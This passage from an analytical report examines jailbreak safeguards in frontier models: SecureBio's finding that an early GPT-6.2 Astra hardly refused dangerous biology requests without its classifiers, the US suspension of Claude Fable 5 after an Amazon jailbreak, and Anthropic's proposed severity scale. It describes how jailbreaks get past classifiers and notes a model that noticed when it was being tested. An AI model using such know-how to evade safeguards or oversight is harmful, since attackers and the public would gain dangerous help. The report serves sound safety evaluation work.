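| Three production configurations | Left in place | On | 100% |
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |

Comparing a production version with the same model without its classifiers shows what the classifiers add, and comparing the version without classifiers with the railfree one shows what the model's refusals add. For the early version, the classifiers added 97.9 percentage points and the model's refusals added 2.1.

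The railfree version also shows how much help an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. It scored 69.8% on the benchmark's dangerous tasks, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. In its early form, GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refused them.

The early version rarely refused requests, so nobody had to jailbreak it. SecureBio reported the gap to OpenAI, and the updated version refused every request with its classifiers still off.

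The 2.1% figure may make the early version look somewhat worse than it was. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and helped with that instead, which a simple count of refusals can't distinguish from helping with the original request. This substitution resembles a safe completion and reduces the immediate risk, but SecureBio points out that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous material.

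### How a working filter hides a missing refusal

Let r be the share of requests that the model refuses, and c the share of the remaining exchanges that the classifiers block. The share that the whole system stops is:

stopped = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)

If the classifiers catch everything, c is 1 and the system stops 100% of requests, whatever r is. A tester with access only to the finished product would therefore have got the same result for both versions, although the early one refused 2.1% of requests and the updated one refused them all.

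The early and updated versions differ when the classifiers fail. Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that gets 10% of exchanges past the classifiers and has no effect on the model's refusals. Of the 100 out of 1,000 requests that get through, the early version would answer about 98 and the updated version would answer none.

A real disguise might well get past both layers, in which case the second layer would help less than this calculation implies. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by training its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes, but this doesn't help if one of the layers is missing.

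SecureBio gives two reasons for wanting refusals behind the classifiers: a jailbreak could bypass the classifiers, or the developer could disable them for trusted customers. The second reason applies less to OpenAI's biology programme, which gives vetted organisations more help with research that has both beneficial and harmful uses, but keeps monitoring on and still blocks the most dangerous requests. A jailbreak that bypasses the classifiers is the bigger worry. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the main model's internal activations, and the company has to retrain and retune them for each new model. A new release can therefore introduce faults in the refusals and the classifiers at about the same time.

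### Virology scores that leave out refusals

SecureBio also ran VCT, the test about problems in virology experiments, on four of the versions. They scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the test covers only single exchanges, not long projects.

It would be easy to read these scores as showing that the safeguards made no difference. But they are refusal-corrected, which means SecureBio left out the questions that the model refused:

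corrected score = correct answers / (all questions − refused questions)

The scores measure how well a model does on the questions it answers, so a version that refused nine questions in ten could still score 61%. A user of the production version might get far fewer answers.

Leaving out refusals can also distort the measure of ability, because a model doesn't refuse questions at random. Suppose a model could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly but refuses 20 of them. If it would have got 16 of those 20 right, it gets 44 of the other 80 right, for a corrected score of 55%. If it would have got only 8 right, it gets 52 of the other 80 right, for a corrected score of 65%. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but the scores differ by more than the whole range among the GPT-6.2 versions.

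The way refusals are counted can change a score a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% or 90.0% on OpenAI's questions about making biological weapons, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals, and would score about 86% with refusals and partial answers left out. In an earlier assessment of another model, frequent refusals limited what SecureBio could conclude from the corrected results.

A railfree version largely avoids this problem because it has almost nothing to leave out. The narrow range of VCT scores is therefore decent evidence that all four versions had much the same knowledge of virology, as expected if they shared a checkpoint. Differences of two or three points probably mean little. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-6 Astra scored lower than the ordinary version on one protein-prediction task (0.35 against 0.40) and higher on a test of how viruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42).

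The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. Both scores come from versions that could still refuse, so some of the gain might reflect a change in which questions the model refused. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on one and worse on two.

None of these scores measures a jailbreak tax. SecureBio compared versions with different safeguards, and a jailbroken model might still do worse than any of them.

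### GPT-6 Astra's resistance and the later regression

The gap is more surprising because GPT-6 Astra had been a large improvement. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that OpenAI's models refused in tests without the production safeguards.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
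| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Computer security | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The table makes GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it was. The prompts came from attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. GPT-6 Astra's scores are more informative, because half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. OpenAI also tried attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from the ones used in training, and GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models. The scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the new models, are weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, since OpenAI notes that some of its gains may come from refusing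 more requests of every kind.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results on 3 September, less than eight weeks before SecureBio received the early GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidently, a new model doesn't automatically refuse what its predecessor refused, even when the predecessor is strong and recent.

Such a gap might not show up in a broad average. In another OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts. If 1% of those prompts had been about evading DNA screening, and the model had answered all of the screening prompts, the score would have fallen only to about 98.8%.

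OpenAI states in the safety overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz relays it, that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. The statement doesn't include the size of the regressions. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting them plainly and thinks the adjustment partly fixed them.

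One would expect moving the refusal boundary to be only a partial remedy. The boundary determines which requests a model declines when it understands them, while jailbreak resistance is how well the model keeps to that boundary under attack. With a stricter boundary, an attacker who pushes the model slightly past it gets a less dangerous answer, but the model isn't necessarily harder to push. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore still resist jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra did.

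SecureBio and OpenAI may be describing the same problem or two different ones. The dates are consistent with a single problem, since OpenAI supplied the updated version shortly before release. But the early version failed on requests that involved no jailbreak, which is a more basic fault than weak resistance to jailbreaks.

### Results for each layer

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results from safety tests run both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work, including under attack.

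Its case study uses models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on those questions and o1 with under 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. Measuring only knowledge would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, and measuring only compliance would have hidden that o1 knew much more than Gemini. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal.

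The GPT-6.2 Astra case supports the argument but also shows that two results can be too few. The model scored 69.8% on the screening benchmark before safeguards and refused 100% of the requests after they were added. GPT-6 Astra would have produced nearly the same two numbers, and a reader couldn't tell from either one that the early GPT-6.2 Astra barely refused anything by itself. Finding that out took a third test, with the classifiers off and the model's own refusals left in place.

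Published results often don't fully show whether a jailbreak can defeat a model's refusal training and leave its abilities intact. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled to measure how well it could break into a simulated company network. According to OpenAI, four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that both got disallowed help and met OpenAI's test for preserving the model's abilities. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the protection came from the model itself.

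Some of OpenAI's other results better separate the effect of the safeguards from the model's ability. Under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security professionals, so the model was able to do the work and the safeguards caused the low figure.

Outsiders have trouble making such comparisons. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and agent software, but the companies' filters stopped so many requests that few decisions by the models were left to study. The balance between refusals by the model and blocks by classifiers also differs between developers, which a single refusal rate for each product would not show. LatchBio attributes the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.6 mainly to the model and not to classifiers.

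The main objection to publishing results for each layer is that attackers can use them to choose which layer to target. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, partly because some details could help an attacker. SecureBio dealt with that risk by publishing after OpenAI had fixed the gap. Readers can also easily mistake a figure like 2.1% for a description of the product, although the production versions blocked everything in the test.

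The timing also weakens one argument for publication. OpenAI supplied the repaired version within a week of a private report, and more than three weeks before the public heard about the problem. The case is stronger evidence for testing each layer than for publishing every result. Publication still lets outsiders check that somebody did the tests, and it may prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Publishing a percentage seems to have little downside once the developer has fixed the problem.

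### What a score of 100% leaves open

OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the gap, and SecureBio used the same one to check the repair. Reusing it was the right way to test whether the repair worked on those requests, but it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the general weakness or only the part this benchmark covers.

GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate on biology questions varied between tests. With its classifiers off, it refused everything in the screening benchmark. On BioTIER, SecureBio's broader set of biology questions, a version with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers it gave may have carried little risk, and OpenAI may draw the line in a different place from SecureBio.

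BioTIER also includes harmless questions, which matter because a model could score 100% on a list of dangerous requests by refusing to discuss biology at all. GPT-6 Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless questions, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its extra caution modestly reduced the share it answered.

A model that refuses every request in a test may still answer some similar ones. If it refuses all 100 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

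A determined attacker would also change the request after each refusal, which the benchmark doesn't test. OpenAI might have made the repair by training the model further, or by switching on a stricter boundary of the kind it had built into GPT-6 Astra. Refusals that depend on a setting could be easier to undo, as they were when one added instruction got a model to do the maths that its system prompt had forbidden.

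GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being tested, according to the OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz relays. A model that refuses because a request looks like a test might not refuse a real attacker. There is no direct evidence that this happened here, and the early version answered nearly all of the same requests, so recognising a test wasn't enough to make it refuse.

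A better test of robustness would have skilled attackers adapt their prompts to the updated version, with its classifiers off, on related tasks that OpenAI hadn't seen. SecureBio's railfree version would be the baseline for judging any jailbreak they found.

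## Claude Fable 5 and a scale for jailbreak severity

OpenAI repaired the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic had no such chance with Claude Fable 5. Three days after Fable 5 was released in June 2026, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with an order that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and the dispute led it to propose a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

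### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison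 (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script to detect when access ended, which was just before 10 p.m. Eastern time.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the less protected version, was therefore available again before Fable 5, but only to users the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

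### What the jailbreak produced

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, and many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work.

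The government evidently took a more serious view in June. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, it worried that a jailbroken frontier model could give offensive cyber capabilities to the wrong people. Anthropic disagreed from the start. In a 12 June statement quoted by Willison, the company called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban, according to a headline that Poireault links to.

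The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI later examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that they agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's side of the argument, but it is Anthropic's summary of the testers' opinion.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, provided the weaker models got no more hints than Fable 5 did. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because finding flaws that every model can find doesn't show whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find harder ones. A tester could check by applying the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but that could mean either that the technique fails on harder tasks or that Amazon's researchers didn't try them.

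### Which safeguard failed

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers but did not unlock the dangerous behaviour that the margin guards against. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

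The model then did what the researchers asked, but its refusal training may not have failed. Finding software flaws is routine work for defenders, and Anthropic may never have trained the model to refuse it. Anthropic's explanation and repair both concern the classifiers, so the known failure was in a system-level safeguard. The Amazon technique might not count as a jailbreak under OpenAI's definition, which requires a prompt to circumvent refusal training.

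Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's safety restrictions with elaborate prompting. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a true jailbreak because it didn't bypass the separate classifiers for subjects such as computer security and bioweapons.

That reply doesn't settle whether the model's own refusals failed. Anthropic lists safety training among its safeguards, so a prompt that defeats only the refusals would seem to count as a jailbreak under the company's definition. But Pliny's claim is unconfirmed until an independent tester repeats the attack and grades the answers. Fable 5 withstood the attacks behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which is evidence that the complete system isn't easy to jailbreak but doesn't show how well the model's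 refusals work on their own.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought they were strong.

The new classifier that blocks the technique also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user may still get the same answer unless the weaker model refuses. Blocking the technique would do more good if the technique also unlocks harder tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. Otherwise, the classifier disrupts legitimate users' work for very little extra safety.

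### Four scores and a level

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers will therefore always have jailbreaks to deal with and need to decide which are urgent. The proof doesn't help them decide, because it doesn't establish how hard a successful prompt is to find or how much it helps an attacker.

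Software companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only computer security and has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work |
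| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

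The scale scores capability gain, which concerns skill in hacking, separately from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that helps expert hackers enormously but takes weeks of clever prompting to apply would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The scores add up to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Its example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

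The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because no quick fix exists or because the jailbreak could be combined with another known weakness.

### How a loss of ability changes the rating

The capability gain score depends partly on the quality of the jailbroken model's answers. Anthropic lowers the score if a technique produces many outputs but only some of them work, because the attacker then needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

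Suppose an expert with existing tools takes 20 hours to find one serious flaw. A jailbroken model provides a list of possible flaws, and the expert needs an hour to check each. If a share p of the list is real, the average time for each real flaw is:

hours per real flaw = 1 / p

| Share of listed flaws that are real | Hours per real flaw | Compared with existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 16 times as fast |
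| 40% | 2.5 | 8 times as fast |
| 5% | 20 | No faster |

If the share is 80% without a jailbreak and 40% with one, the jailbreak tax is 50%, but the expert still works eight times as fast as before. If the jailbreak cuts the share to 5%, the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it defeats every safeguard. The importance of the tax therefore depends on how far the model leads other tools. Zhu and colleagues found small losses in strong Claude models, so for a model well ahead of its rivals, most of the gain would probably remain.

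The example depends on checking being slow. But an attacker has much less checking to do if the model writes a working demonstration of each flaw, as Fable 5 did for one of Amazon's.

Poor reliability can lower the rating twice, since a jailbreak that needs many retries also loses points for ease of weaponization. But Anthropic allows assessors to raise the level if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is unreliable. This exception is sensible because an attacker who gets one such flaw out of a hundred attempts may not need another.

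### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could. In a third, a present-day model behaves the same way, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

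The scores below are invented and use an assumed range of 0 to 4 for every axis. The middle column adds a period in which a few specialist tools could find the flaw.

| | No other tool finds it | A few tools find it | Every scanner finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The other three axes together | 7 | 7 | Not scored |
| Total | 11 | 8 | CJS-0 |

The total falls by only three points, to 8, as other tools catch up most of the way with the jailbroken model, then drops to 0 when they match it. Choosing between 0 and 1 for capability gain is a matter of judgement, but that choice can determine whether a jailbreak gets a substantial rating or none.

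Measuring against current tools makes sense for estimating how much new danger a jailbreak creates. If we accept Anthropic's comparison, this method would rate Amazon's finding CJS-0 or close to it. But in the Log4Shell example, the rating applies to one output, whereas developers need to rate a technique. A technique that found Log4Shell in 2021 might find a different, unknown flaw today, and its capability gain would then still be high.

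The rating also depends on the model. A jailbreak that adds nothing on a weak model could be critical on its successor if it still works there, so a CJS level is hard to interpret without the assessment date and model version.

### Whether the scores should be added

Multiplying seems more natural than adding. A jailbreak that helps twice as much, on twice as many tasks, for twice as many attackers might do eight times the damage. If G, B, W and D are the real quantities behind the four axes, the harm would be roughly their product, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

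log(G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D

Adding the scores is therefore sound if a point on any axis represents the same multiple of harm, such as a tripling. Anthropic's description of the levels as "logarithmic in spirit" suggests something similar, but doesn't establish that the multiple is the same on every axis. Publishing a secret technique could multiply the number of attackers by thousands, while extending a technique from one kind of target to several might multiply the damage by ten. If both changes added the same number of points, the scale would give discoverability too little weight.

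Adding the scores also lets high ones make up for a low one. If the axes run from 0 to 4, a public prompt that helps experts only slightly could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that gives expert-level help could score 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. Ranking the public prompt higher is defensible while the other technique stays secret, but the order would be badly wrong once the technique leaked. Assessors are allowed to raise the secret technique's rating in advance, but not to lower the public prompt's rating, however little help the prompt gives.

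The rules for scoring discoverability can also conflict. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. An easily found technique that a trusted researcher reports privately meets both conditions. It should surely get the full score, because the researcher's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding it.

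FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs are easier to compare than points, since $300 is a tenth of $3,000. But cost measures only how difficult the attack is, and a developer would still need to measure what the attacker gains from it.

Resilient Cyber objects that four scores can't capture how a particular organisation uses a model. The same jailbreak does far more damage to a model that can operate a company's systems by itself than to a customer service chatbot. CVSS has the same weakness, and it also leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. According to the newsletter, the American cybersecurity agency CISA now sets repair deadlines with a decision procedure instead of CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

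Anthropic's four axes don't include active use either, but its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms such a case. Evidence of real attacks would be a natural addition to the scale, though developers would often get this evidence too late to prevent harm.

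### Who decides what counts as an existing tool

Capability gain depends on the baseline used for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, described baselining as an open question that might benefit from common industry practices in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

Anthropic compares the help a jailbreak gives with what widely available tools offer, including scanners, public exploit software and other AI models. It is unclear whether a rival's model should count if it helps only after being jailbroken too. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that an attacker could easily get help from either. Counting jailbroken models is realistic, but one company's poor safeguards would then make another company's jailbreaks look less serious.

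The logic can become circular. Suppose two companies release equally capable new models, and attackers jailbreak both. Each company can argue that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because the other's jailbroken model offers the same help. Both jailbreaks then get CJS-0, even though attackers have gained an ability that nobody had a month earlier. Assessors could avoid this by comparing new jailbreaks with the tools available before either release. They would eventually have to update that baseline, or they would rate old and widely available abilities as new dangers.

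The baseline also affects what Anthropic tries to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop users from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. It puts vulnerabilities that those models can easily find in a lower-risk category, where it expects to allow many requests because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. As other models improve, more of this work should move into that category. If Anthropic overestimated what other models can do, it would block too little and also underrate the severity of any resulting jailbreaks.

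A shared scale might not have settled the June dispute either. If the Commerce Department had compared Fable 5 with different tools than Anthropic did, the two would have disagreed about capability gain, and a score of zero for capability gain overrides everything else on the scale. With the scale, they would at least have seen where they disagreed.

### Developers as their own graders

A developer has an interest in rating its own jailbreaks as minor. Anthropic proposed its scale while arguing that a jailbreak of its own model had caused an unnecessary suspension, and its argument relied on capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring. The argument could still be right, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test because Anthropic named the models it used for comparison. The rule against lowering a level limits a developer's discretion, but it doesn't help if the developer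 wrongly scores capability gain as zero, because the minimum level is then CJS-0.

People who report jailbreaks already face this problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, and so has unusually good access to them. Developers may sometimes be right to dispute a rating, since researchers also have reasons to make their discoveries sound important. An outside assessor could judge between them, but would need to run the jailbreak on the model and on the comparison tools.

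Scoring only what the model writes can reduce such disputes. The AI security group 0DIN does this with its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, described in *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026). For subjects such as illicit drugs and chemical threats, it assigns a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model gives, then combines the scores into a rating from 0 to 10. Assessors don't need to agree on a baseline, and the rating needn't change as other tools improve. But a model that repeats information from a public website could score as high as one that reveals something new. The framework is better suited to comparing how far jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards than to deciding which ones justify an emergency response.

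Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to own any severity scale and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guidance. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in its success. Its members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and people from American government agencies, so developers would have a say but not sole control.

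In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposed a common CVSS-style scale that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). A common scale would make it harder for any one company to choose rules that suit it, but the Forum's members would still share an interest in a generous baseline.
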